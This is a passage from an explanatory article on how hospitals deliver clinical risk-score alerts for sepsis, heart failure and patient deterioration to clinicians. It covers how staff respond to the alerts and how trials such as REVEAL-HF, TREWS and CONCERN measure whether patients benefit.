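A doctor can see an alert and still not change the patient's treatment. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) describes the REVEAL-HF trial, which randomly assigned 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System to an alert group or usual care. When doctors entered orders for a patient in the alert group, they saw the patient's estimated chance of dying within a year. A colored bar placed the estimate in one of five categories from very low to very high, according to The Hospitalist.

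The model ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.74, but the alerts made no measurable difference. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% under usual care. Doctors in both groups were about equally likely to prescribe heart failure drugs at discharge, arrange an implanted defibrillator or refer the patient to palliative care.

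In Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), Ahmad said that clinicians don't know what to do with a risk estimate unless it comes with a recommendation. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 25% chance of dying within a year still has to work out which drug to add, if any. The trial's registered plan, according to Veeva's *Risk EValuation And Its Impact on ClinicAL Decision Making and Outcomes*, included links to treatment guidelines beside the estimate, but a doctor would still have to find the part that applies. The Vanderbilt alert instead prompted one specific action that a clinician could take during the visit.

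The characteristics of the patients in the trial may provide two further reasons. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that about 74% of them had an estimated risk below 15%, which gave doctors little reason to intensify treatment. Only 23% had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, meaning the heart pumps out an unusually small share of its blood with each beat. Standard heart failure drugs and defibrillators have the clearest benefit for these patients, so many of the alerts concerned people with fewer proven options.

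Doctors may also have ignored the alerts, as Ahmad acknowledged when he first presented the results. The median number of alerts per patient was nine. The trial can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that adding a recommendation would have changed the result.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke sends its sepsis score to a rapid response nurse. The model uses 86 variables to score emergency patients, and those at high risk appear on a mobile dashboard that the nurse watches. The nurse reads the record of each new patient on the dashboard and, if sepsis seems plausible, calls the treating physician to discuss the model's output and the record. The physician decides whether to order tests and treatment.

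Duke's experience with the NEWS alert probably made it more attractive to have a nurse phone the physician, since frontline nurses there had ignored most of the alerts. A phone call is harder to dismiss than an on-screen alert, and the physician can ask the caller questions. The nurse can also filter out flags that make no clinical sense, such as one for a patient already being treated for sepsis.

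The arrangement depends on a nurse having time to watch the dashboard, and an emergency elsewhere in the hospital can call her away. According to Amusa and colleagues, interviews showed that the rapid response nurses used the system a lot, but Duke did not publish usage figures. After launch, compliance doubled for the package of sepsis care that SEP-1 requires within three hours. This change followed the whole program, including the staff training, so it can't be credited to the choice of recipient alone.

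### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a health system based in California, started with a simpler design for its deterioration model, Advance Alert Monitor. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot at two community hospitals. Every six hours, the software calculated each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours and showed it in the patient list. If the risk was 8% or more, a rapid response nurse took new vital signs, assessed the patient and informed the doctor. At this threshold, the model identified about a quarter of deteriorating patients, but staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 flagged patients to find one true case, a workload clinicians considered acceptable.

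The pilot exposed practical problems that the team would not have predicted from accuracy figures. Doctors made their rounds at different times in the two hospitals, so each hospital needed its own six-hour schedule for updating scores. One updated them at 10:00 and 4:00, a.m. and p.m., and the other at 8:00 and 2:00. Doctors also had to document their response to each alert. The first form covered every organ system, which annoyed doctors who already knew the patient. After more than 30 revisions, the team settled on a short note about the main risk and the plan to reduce it.

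The rapid response nurses answered cardiac arrest calls first, ordinary rapid response calls second, and the model's alerts third. This order makes sense for a 12-hour forecast, but an alert could go unanswered for a long time on a busy night.

When Kaiser extended the program to 19 more hospitals, it changed the recipient. As Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, explain, it removed the scores from frontline clinicians' dashboards and added a team of remote nurses who work around the clock. The process now has six steps:

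1. The software scans the records every hour and issues an alert if a patient's risk is above the threshold.
2. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and decides whether someone at the hospital needs to respond.
3. If so, the remote nurse calls the hospital's rapid response nurse, and they review the case together.
4. The rapid response nurse and the patient's own nurse assess the patient and take new vital signs.
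5. The rapid response nurse consults the hospitalist (a doctor who specializes in inpatient care) about further treatment, palliative care or both.
6. The remote nurse follows the chart afterward to check that the hospital has met the program's standards.

Gabriel Escobar, who led the evaluation of the alert program, explained in Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* that trained nurses outside the hospital screen the alerts so that bedside staff aren't interrupted unnecessarily.

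Sharing a team of nurses across 21 hospitals makes round-the-clock coverage affordable. The program handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day, so a single hospital could hardly justify a nurse on duty at all hours.

Screening takes time because a chart review and a phone call come before anyone sees the patient. That delay matters little if the model predicts 12 hours ahead, but it could use up most of a one-hour warning. Taking the scores off the dashboards adds another risk, because if a remote nurse wrongly dismisses an alert, the ward staff can't see a score that might lead them to question the decision.

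### RWJBarnabas's tiers

Before RWJBarnabas sent Deterioration Index alerts straight to its rapid response teams, a committee tested the index at the system's main hospital, starting in February 2023. The committee checked how often alerts went off and for which patients. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it made the alerts less sensitive and then divided the scores into green (low), yellow (from about 30) and red (from 60) tiers.

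When a patient's score turns red, the software texts the main reason for the alert to the team's phones, unless the alert would be redundant. Pennic reports that it sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. According to HealthLeaders, the team usually consists of a nurse and either a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner.

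The committee chose this team over the bedside nurse and the attending physician to limit the administrative burden and avoid delays in care. This only works if a team is always available. Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical officer, said the program had shown the need to standardize these teams, with a full team on duty 24 hours a day (Southwick, 2026, *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*). A small hospital whose rapid response nurse also looks after intensive care patients would find this harder.

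An alert to the team does not always lead to a visit. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the share of high-risk hospital stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the program began, so more than 60% still had none. The rules that suppress alerts may explain some of these stays, and in other cases the team may have decided that a visit was unnecessary.

RWJBarnabas uses a high threshold and automatic rules to limit false alarms, while Kaiser pays nurses to screen the alerts. Both systems reported lower mortality after introducing their programs, so other hospitals have little basis for choosing between them on outcomes alone. A hospital with a strong rapid response team and no sister hospitals to share costs would find the RWJBarnabas design easier to copy.

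### What to show beside the score

The recipient of an alert needs to know why the score is high. In CONCERN, double-clicking the colored icon opens a page that lists the factors behind the score, and clicking a factor shows the relevant data from the patient's chart. The developers chose logistic regression partly because clinicians in focus groups wanted a model they could understand, and partly because it was the easiest to run on one hospital system's existing computers.

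The contributing factors listed with a score explain the score, but not necessarily the illness. If a sepsis alert lists a lactate of 4, a doctor knows where to start. If CONCERN lists unusually frequent vital sign checks, the doctor learns that a nurse has been watching the patient closely and has to ask the nurse why. Some factors, such as age, can raise a score without suggesting any action.

The score's recent trend helps clinicians judge how urgent an alert is, because a score of 60 means something different in a patient who was at 30 last night than in one who has been near 60 for three days. CONCERN plots the past 72 hours of scores on the same page as the contributing factors.

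Alerts can include suggested orders, which give clinicians the next step that the heart failure alerts lacked. Some sepsis alerts link to a ready-made set of orders, which the clinician opens by ticking a box. However, the link makes unnecessary treatment just as easy to order as necessary treatment. At the example hospital, where 16% of flagged patients have sepsis, an order set with antibiotics already selected would propose them for about five patients without sepsis for every one with it. It would be safer to preselect the blood tests and leave the antibiotics for the doctor to choose.

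The display should also show when the model has too little information. CONCERN shows a gray icon until a patient has been in the unit for 12 hours, so that staff don't mistake a missing score for a low one. Hospitals could do the same with version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model for patients who have no blood count in their first hour. Staff also need a caution about low scores, because the threshold in Kaiser's pilot missed about three-quarters of deteriorating patients. The pilot hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help.

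It is hard to tell from the live trials how much explanations contribute. The CONCERN trial compared units that had the score, factors and trend with units that had none of them, so the lower mortality it found can't be credited to the explanations. In the Vanderbilt trial, both groups had access to the same alert window, so the trial measured the effect of interrupting clinicians, not the effect of the window's contents. A direct test would give some clinicians the score with its contributing factors and others the score alone, then compare what they did for their patients.

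## How clinicians interpret scores and act on them

A clinician who gets an alert usually has information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as how the patient looks and what the team has already ruled out. The clinician compares the score with this information to see whether it adds anything new, then decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or treatment, call a colleague or wait.

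How much a flag should change a clinician's estimate of the probability of sepsis depends on her estimate before the flag. The model in the example hospital flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of sepsis by six (0.60 / 0.10). The absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.44 (0.40 / 0.90).

| Doctor's own estimate of the chance of sepsis | After a flag | With no flag |
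|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 72% | 16% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

A doctor who already thinks a patient has a 50% chance of infection will probably treat the patient with or without a flag from the model. At 1%, a flag might justify another look but not antibiotics. A flag is most likely to change treatment between these extremes, when the doctor suspects an infection but hasn't acted on it. The score should change her estimate less if it is based on the same signs she is using, such as a fever and fast pulse, than if it is based on different information.

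### TREWS at five hospitals

Clinicians answered most of the alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. A physician or other provider can respond to each alert by confirming that the patient has sepsis, dismissing the alert, or pausing it until more information is available. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two years at three community and two academic hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters, issued 31,591 alerts and identified 82% of sepsis cases.

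Providers evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. Henry and colleagues report that with most other systems, users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

The 38% isn't an independent measure of accuracy, because the providers had just seen an alert suggesting sepsis. A provider's evaluation of an alert also doesn't show that the alert changed anything, since the provider may already have made the diagnosis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that patients had lower mortality when clinicians acted on their alerts within three hours, but this association may not be causal.

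The circumstances surrounding an alert seem to have had little effect on who responded. One of the TREWS researchers said in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that these "environmental variables" had minimal impact. Interviews suggest that users' experience with the system mattered more. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the five hospitals, a community hospital with 285 beds. The clinicians said they came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, and because colleagues or department heads recommended it. They had also been able to question the developers and ask for changes.

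Few of the clinicians understood how the model worked. Some thought it compared each reading with a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had done. This didn't deter them, and they said that knowing the model's logic in a particular case would not change their decision. The alert page marked the most influential readings with a star, but clinicians had little time to explore features like this.

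The clinicians cared more about being able to check an alert against the patient in front of them. At their request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sent an alert. Waiting probably made clinicians more willing to respond, but it gave up some warning time. Clinicians in the vignette survey described earlier wanted to start antibiotics well before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which also require organ dysfunction. When the interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some clinicians wanted evidence from a trial. Others would need to see for themselves that patients whose alerts they had dismissed turned out to have sepsis.

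The interviews may make TREWS sound more popular than it was. People who volunteer for an interview may like a system more than their colleagues do, and the interviewers belonged to a research team that included the system's developers.

### Four ways an alert can fail

If a score doesn't improve care, the hospital's records can help show why.

| What goes wrong | Likely sign in the records | What might help |
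|---|---|---|
| Clinicians dismiss alerts unread | They close alerts within seconds, whether the score is high or very high | Fewer alerts, or a different recipient |
| Clinicians read alerts but learn nothing | They had ordered the tests or antibiotics before the alert | Earlier alerts, or none once treatment has begun |
| Clinicians follow wrong scores | More flagged patients without the condition get treatment for it | A response that starts with an assessment, and feedback on past cases |
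| Clinicians take low scores as reassurance | Patients with the condition but no flag get treatment later than before launch | Training on what the model misses, and other ways to call for help |

The hospital needs to know which problem it has, because the remedies can conflict. For example, lowering the threshold may bring earlier alerts, but it also produces more of them, which gives staff who already dismiss alerts unread more reason to do so.

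### Alerts that staff dismiss

Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026. Staff may have noticed a higher share, since a nurse can read an alert and go straight to the patient without clicking on it.

Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the rule-based alert that TREWS replaced prompted another lactate test every time a patient's chart was opened, even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Dismissing that alert unread does little harm to that patient, but the habit may carry over to the next patient, whose alert may be the first sign of sepsis.

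Staff may also stop looking at a score that often contradicts them. Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* that physicians and nurses at a large American hospital system made little use of either the Epic Deterioration Index or NEWS. The researchers blame the scores' low accuracy, which often put them at odds with clinicians' judgment. They had built a replacement, so they had some reason to stress the older scores' weaknesses. A score is useful to clinicians only if it sometimes contradicts them, so before giving up on one, a hospital should check whether the score or the clinicians were right when they disagreed.

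The replacement issues predictions at 8:00 a.m., to fit the doctors' rounds, and clinicians helped set its alert thresholds. This should make the score easier to use, but a patient who deteriorates in the afternoon will not have a new score until the next morning.

### Alerts that add nothing new

Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff about 362 individual sepsis alerts over six weeks in late 2016 at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. Nurses answered the first survey within six hours of the alert for half of the alerts, and providers (the clinicians responsible for treatment decisions) did so for 30%.

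| Response within six hours | Nurses (180) | Providers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Providers thought sepsis was present in 40% of cases but said only 9% of alerts changed what they did. The alert seems to have confirmed a diagnosis many of them had already made. Nurses may have found the alerts more useful because they can respond by watching a patient more closely, even if the doctor has already ordered treatment.

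The system may have been useful despite the low figure for providers. If the providers who replied were typical, the alerts changed management about 33 times in six weeks. That could be worth the interruptions if the changes were right, but the survey can't show whether they were. With a 30% response rate, the true number could also be quite different.

Emergency physicians at Duke made similar complaints about Sepsis Watch. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of them and eight rapid response nurses in early 2019. One physician said that the Sepsis Watch nurse called about an hour after every order for blood cultures. By then the physician had already considered an infection and decided that the patient didn't need the full set of sepsis treatments. The call interrupted the physician to report the physician's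 own suspicion. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had the same problem with antibiotic orders.

The physicians also said that calls were hard to time well, because a call had to come after the physician had evaluated the patient but before he or she had diagnosed sepsis or finished ordering treatment. They thought the system would be more useful to doctors in training, or at hospitals with fewer resources or a poor record of treating sepsis. This is plausible, because a flag helps more when the clinician is less likely to have already recognized the problem. A survey of experienced emergency physicians may therefore underestimate how useful the same score could be elsewhere.

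A program can change care even when its individual alerts add nothing. One Duke physician described being more alert to sepsis as a result of imagining the Sepsis Watch staff looking down from upstairs. A log of alerts and responses would not show this effect, because the physician might treat the patient before any alert went out.

### Following a wrong score

In a randomized experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians can recognize bad advice from a model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The Hospitalist reports that they read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw six predictions from AI models, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

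In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe an experiment in which models rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray areas the model had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older, and the heatmap could reveal the error by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density.

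Without a model, clinicians made the right diagnosis about 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. At these rates, if the model gave biased advice for about one patient in five, the harm would cancel the benefit of accurate advice for the other four.

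Clinicians on a ward might follow a wrong model more or less often than those in the experiment. They can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, which should expose some errors. Most risk scores also prompt an assessment rather than name a diagnosis. But a busy clinician may check the model's advice less carefully than someone reading a vignette, and the TREWS users rarely had time for explanations. The experiment is good evidence that clinicians can follow a wrong model and that an explanation may not prevent this, but the 11.3-point drop is not a reliable estimate of how often it happens in hospitals.

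Clinicians on a ward can also learn from experience how much to trust a model. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped build Sepsis Watch, observed in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot but adjusted over time. Staff can only adjust if they find out when the model was wrong. If a patient gets antibiotics for an infection she never had and recovers, everyone may conclude that the alert was right. Several Duke physicians asked for feedback on past cases, which would help them recognize such errors.

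An alert can also lead to the wrong treatment even if the score is right. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis flag that appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure at a Nevada hospital. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping out in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might have ended up in her lungs. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

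The story comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment. The woman may well have had sepsis, so an audit might count the flag as correct. The danger came from a protocol in which a flag led to treatment without an assessment first.

### Taking a low score as reassurance

Low scores are harder to study because they don't trigger an alert, so there is no response to measure. Surveys like the one in Philadelphia cover alerts that went off, so they can't identify doctors who stopped worrying about a patient because there was no alert.

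Sepsis tools miss enough cases that clinicians could be falsely reassured when no alert appears. TREWS gave no alert for nearly one in five sepsis cases. At Duke, an emergency physician told Sandhu and colleagues about at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Some TREWS users also feared that colleagues would rely on the tool to decide what to do and stop assessing patients themselves.

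The table at the start of this section shows that a doctor who puts the chance of sepsis at 30% should lower it only to 16% if the model doesn't flag the patient. That is about the same as the average risk among flagged patients at the example hospital, so she should still assess the patient. The 1.4% risk among all unflagged patients doesn't apply here, because no one had a reason to suspect sepsis in most of them.

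A hospital can look for false reassurance by comparing how quickly unflagged patients with sepsis get antibiotics before and after launch. For the period before launch, it can use the silent run to identify patients the model would not have flagged. A longer delay after launch would be a warning sign, though changes in staffing or patient mix could also cause it.

### The nurse's phone call

Rapid response nurses at Duke have to explain to physicians why a patient's risk score is a reason to reconsider the patient's care. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 Data & Society report by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, calls this "repair work". The new system disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors. Nurses did most of the work of repairing those relations, and others often overlooked that work.

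Part of the difficulty was that a nurse who normally takes orders from physicians had to call a senior emergency physician, often a stranger, and raise a diagnosis that the physician had not made. In Hao (2023), *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, one nurse recalls her reaction to the plan as "Are you kidding me?" Some physicians were suspicious at first. A nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that these physicians worried about malpractice suits if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

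The nurses also couldn't explain the model's high scores. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked, because the warning came from an algorithm. So before calling, the nurses looked for clinical reasons in the patient's history, laboratory results, medications and notes, a step that Sendak and colleagues had not planned. If the record contained too little, they often waited for more results.

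The nurses also worked out what to say to physicians. One described opening with the patient's name and risk level, then mentioning a symptom and the tests or drugs the physician had already ordered, to show that she had read the chart. She ended by asking whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. A question was easier for the physician to accept than an instruction, and asking one kept her within Duke's rule that the nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

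The PPV of a high-risk flag was 20%, so nurses had to review about five flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If each review and call took 15 minutes, finding one case would take 75 minutes of a nurse's time. Reaching a busy physician could take another hour or two. Hao reports that the nurses decided to call once a day about all the high-risk patients, when physicians were least busy. This would have reduced interruptions, but the model predicts sepsis within four hours, and according to Sendak and colleagues, sepsis at Duke began an average of two hours after admission. A daily call would therefore have come too late for many patients.

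A hospital that buys a similar model but has no one to do this work should not expect the same response from its physicians. Duke's experience also helps explain why TREWS users could be indifferent to how the model worked while Duke's physicians kept asking for reasons. TREWS users could check the patient themselves when they saw an alert, whereas the caller at Duke needed a clinical argument to persuade someone else to change course.

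### Nurses' objections and involvement in design

Some nurses object that alerts increase their work without an increase in staff. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente who also serves on a rapid response team, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from the central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk.

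A false alarm rate of one in two would be unusually low for a deterioration model, and far lower than the rate in Kaiser's pilot. Mitchell's complaint is therefore hard to resolve by improving the model. Even an accurate alert can do harm if the nurse has to leave a sicker patient to respond to it. Letting nurses decide which patient to see first would address this more directly than a better model would. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems.

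Nurses also object to losing authority over their patients' care while remaining responsible for what happens. Hart's refusal to give fluids was sound clinical judgment, but it looked like disobedience at the time. At UC Davis Health, nurse and union representative Melissa Beebe asked how quickly nurses would have to respond to alerts from a wearable sensor called BioButton, and says leaders had few clear answers. She found the alerts vague, and nurses often noticed the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

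Hospitals that involved nurses from the start report a better reception. At Duke, two rapid response nurses helped design Sepsis Watch and its training materials. The first users tried it during a three-month silent run, and two months into the pilot the team released a new version of the display in response to feedback. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a model that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who now leads the hospital's digital work, says many staff use it, partly because the wound-care nurse trains her colleagues.

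It is difficult to tell how much of the difference comes from involving nurses. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's success to designing it with nurses and intensive care doctors, but acknowledges that TREWS and the Epic model also differed in training data, prediction targets and institutional support. At Duke, the nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed were much more positive than the physicians, but three of the eight nurses had helped develop the system and were judging their own work, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses also chose when to call the physicians, who were interrupted by the calls.

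Involving nurses in the design can make alerts clearer and give nurses explicit permission to override them, but it doesn't give nurses more time. A hospital short of nursing staff would still have to hire more or send fewer alerts.

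## Measuring whether patients do better

Clinicians can read and act on every alert without any patient being better off. To find out whether alerts help, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without them, which requires a comparison group of similar patients whose clinicians received no alerts. Checking whether flagged patients improved after their alerts isn't enough, because a score tends to cross the threshold when a patient looks sickest, and many patients would get better from that point anyway.

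It also needs a lot of patients. In the earlier illustration, the sepsis model at the example hospital prevents three deaths a year. Suppose that 45 of the hospital's 300 sepsis patients (15%) would die without the model and 42 (14%) die with it. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.86) / (0.15 − 0.14)² ≈ 19,400

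patients with sepsis. The hospital would take about 130 years to treat enough patients for both groups. Trials that count deaths therefore tend to need many wards or several hospitals, while smaller trials usually measure something that changes more readily, such as the time to antibiotics. Faster treatment helps only some patients, so a trial can show that an alert speeds up care without showing that anyone benefited.

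Researchers form the comparison group in five main ways.

| Design | Groups | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing patients | Patients whose alerts staff can see, and patients whose alerts the software hides | The same clinicians treat both groups and may carry habits over |
| Randomizing wards | Wards with the score and wards without it | There are few wards, and patients move between them |
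| Stepped-wedge rollout | Wards that have started and wards still waiting, in a random order | Care may change for other reasons during the rollout |
| Regression discontinuity | Patients just above the alert threshold and patients just below it | The result applies only to patients near the threshold |
| Before and after | Patients from before the launch and patients from after it | Anything else that changed at about the same time |

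### Randomizing patients

In the simplest trial, the software scores every patient, but staff see alerts only for a randomly chosen group. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model this way in an emergency department in Cleveland. In the alert group, a flag appeared in the record and the software also notified the department's pharmacist. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that, among the trial's 598 patients, those in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the next 28 days, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

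Version 1 had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, so here a mediocre model accompanied better outcomes. The pharmacist may explain part of the improvement, since a pharmacist who knows about a patient can help get the drug to the bedside. The trial tested the flag and the notification together, so it can't separate their effects. The gain of 1.6 days also seems too large for a difference of 42 minutes in antibiotic timing. If each hour of delay raises mortality by about 4%, 42 minutes would change it by about 3%. Chance probably contributed, as it easily can in a trial of this size.

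Two trials at a hospital in St. Louis show that an accurate alert can fail to help. In the first, Bailey and colleagues (2013) sent real-time alerts about deteriorating ward patients to the nurse manager. According to *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, the trial covered 19,116 patients, and the alerts were highly specific for transfer to intensive care and death. But flagged patients were equally likely to be transferred or to die whether or not the nurse manager received the alert. In a trial of 571 patients, Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent alerts to the rapid response team instead. Stays were about a day shorter, but the alerts did not reduce transfers or deaths. A trial this small could have detected only a very large effect on deaths, so it remains unclear whether changing the recipient helped.

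Alerts may also do harm. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to an alert or usual care. The alert notified clinicians that a patient's kidney function had already fallen sharply, so it detected kidney injury rather than predicting it. Overall, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care.

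Those two hospitals contributed only 765 patients, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference. It may be due to chance, which is more likely when researchers compare several subgroups. Still, the alert did not come with a specific treatment, and a doctor who reacts to it by stopping a drug or giving extra fluid can make a patient worse. A hospital would not have looked for these deaths if it had assumed the alert was harmless.

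### Randomizing wards

Hiding alerts for half the patients on a ward is awkward when the whole team shares one patient list. Doctors who learn from the visible alerts to look for certain signs may also change how they treat patients whose alerts are hidden, which would make the alerts look less useful than they are. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomizing whole wards instead of individual patients.

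The price is statistical. Patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike and each extra patient adds less information. If a trial has n patients, m on each ward, and a correlation of ρ between patients on the same ward, it contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

unrelated patients. The largest ward-randomized trial of a deterioration score had 60,893 hospital encounters on 74 units, or about 823 per unit. With a correlation of only 0.002, these would be worth about 23,000 unrelated patients.

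That trial tested CONCERN, the model that estimates risk from nurses' charting and shows a colored icon in the patient list. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues assigned 37 units to the icon and 37 to usual care, at two academic medical centers and two community hospitals (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025.

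| First event in the hospital stay | CONCERN units (33,024 encounters) | Usual-care units (27,869 encounters) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 |
| Discharge alive, with none of these | 30,754 (93%) | 25,521 (92%) | 1.11 |

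The reported 35.6% reduction in the risk of death comes from the hazard ratio of 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). At any given point in their stay, patients on CONCERN units died at about 64% of the usual-care rate, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care. There were 55 deaths per 10,000 encounters on CONCERN units and 95 under usual care, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one death avoided for every 250 patients. A hospital needs this absolute difference to estimate how many lives the icon might save.

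The analysis of the CONCERN trial counted each patient only under their first event, which is why the rows of the table add up to the total number of encounters. A patient who developed sepsis and later died counts only under sepsis. About 2,100 patients in each group had sepsis, an arrest or an unplanned transfer first, and the death figures leave out any who died afterward. The trial therefore does not show that CONCERN cut all hospital deaths by a third.

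This matters because the icon seems to have led to more transfers to intensive care. If a patient who would have died on the ward died in intensive care instead, her death would be counted in the third row rather than the first. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 447 transfers rather than 505, and about 314 deaths rather than 181. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, the group would still have had 75 fewer deaths than expected. Some of the benefit therefore looks real, but the relative reduction in all deaths could be smaller. If 15% of the patients with another first event later died in both groups, total mortality would be 1.5% with CONCERN and 2.1% without it, a reduction of 28%.

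The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a very sick patient. If the patient agreed to one and then died, the death would not count, and the CONCERN group would look safer even though no one had lived longer. Researchers can avoid this by counting every death, including those that follow such orders.

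The groups also differed somewhat by chance. Twelve of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units, and the usual-care patients had slightly more chronic illness. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the hazard ratio. The 2024 analysis found that stays were about 9% shorter with CONCERN, but *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 correction to the published paper that reduces the difference to about 4%.

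Clinicians can undo random assignment by moving patients between beds. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a display of patients' risk over time, calculated partly from continuous heart and breathing monitors. Some beds had the display and others did not. Patients' outcomes did not improve, but clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the display beds, and in the analysis patients were not followed after they moved.

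Yin and colleagues note that clinicians preferred to put patients who seemed sicker in beds with the display. This would have removed some of the sickest patients from the comparison group just before they deteriorated, so that group would have looked healthier, which could have hidden a benefit. Clinicians also seem to have valued the display, since they moved patients to those beds, although it did not measurably help their patients.

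### Starting wards in a random order

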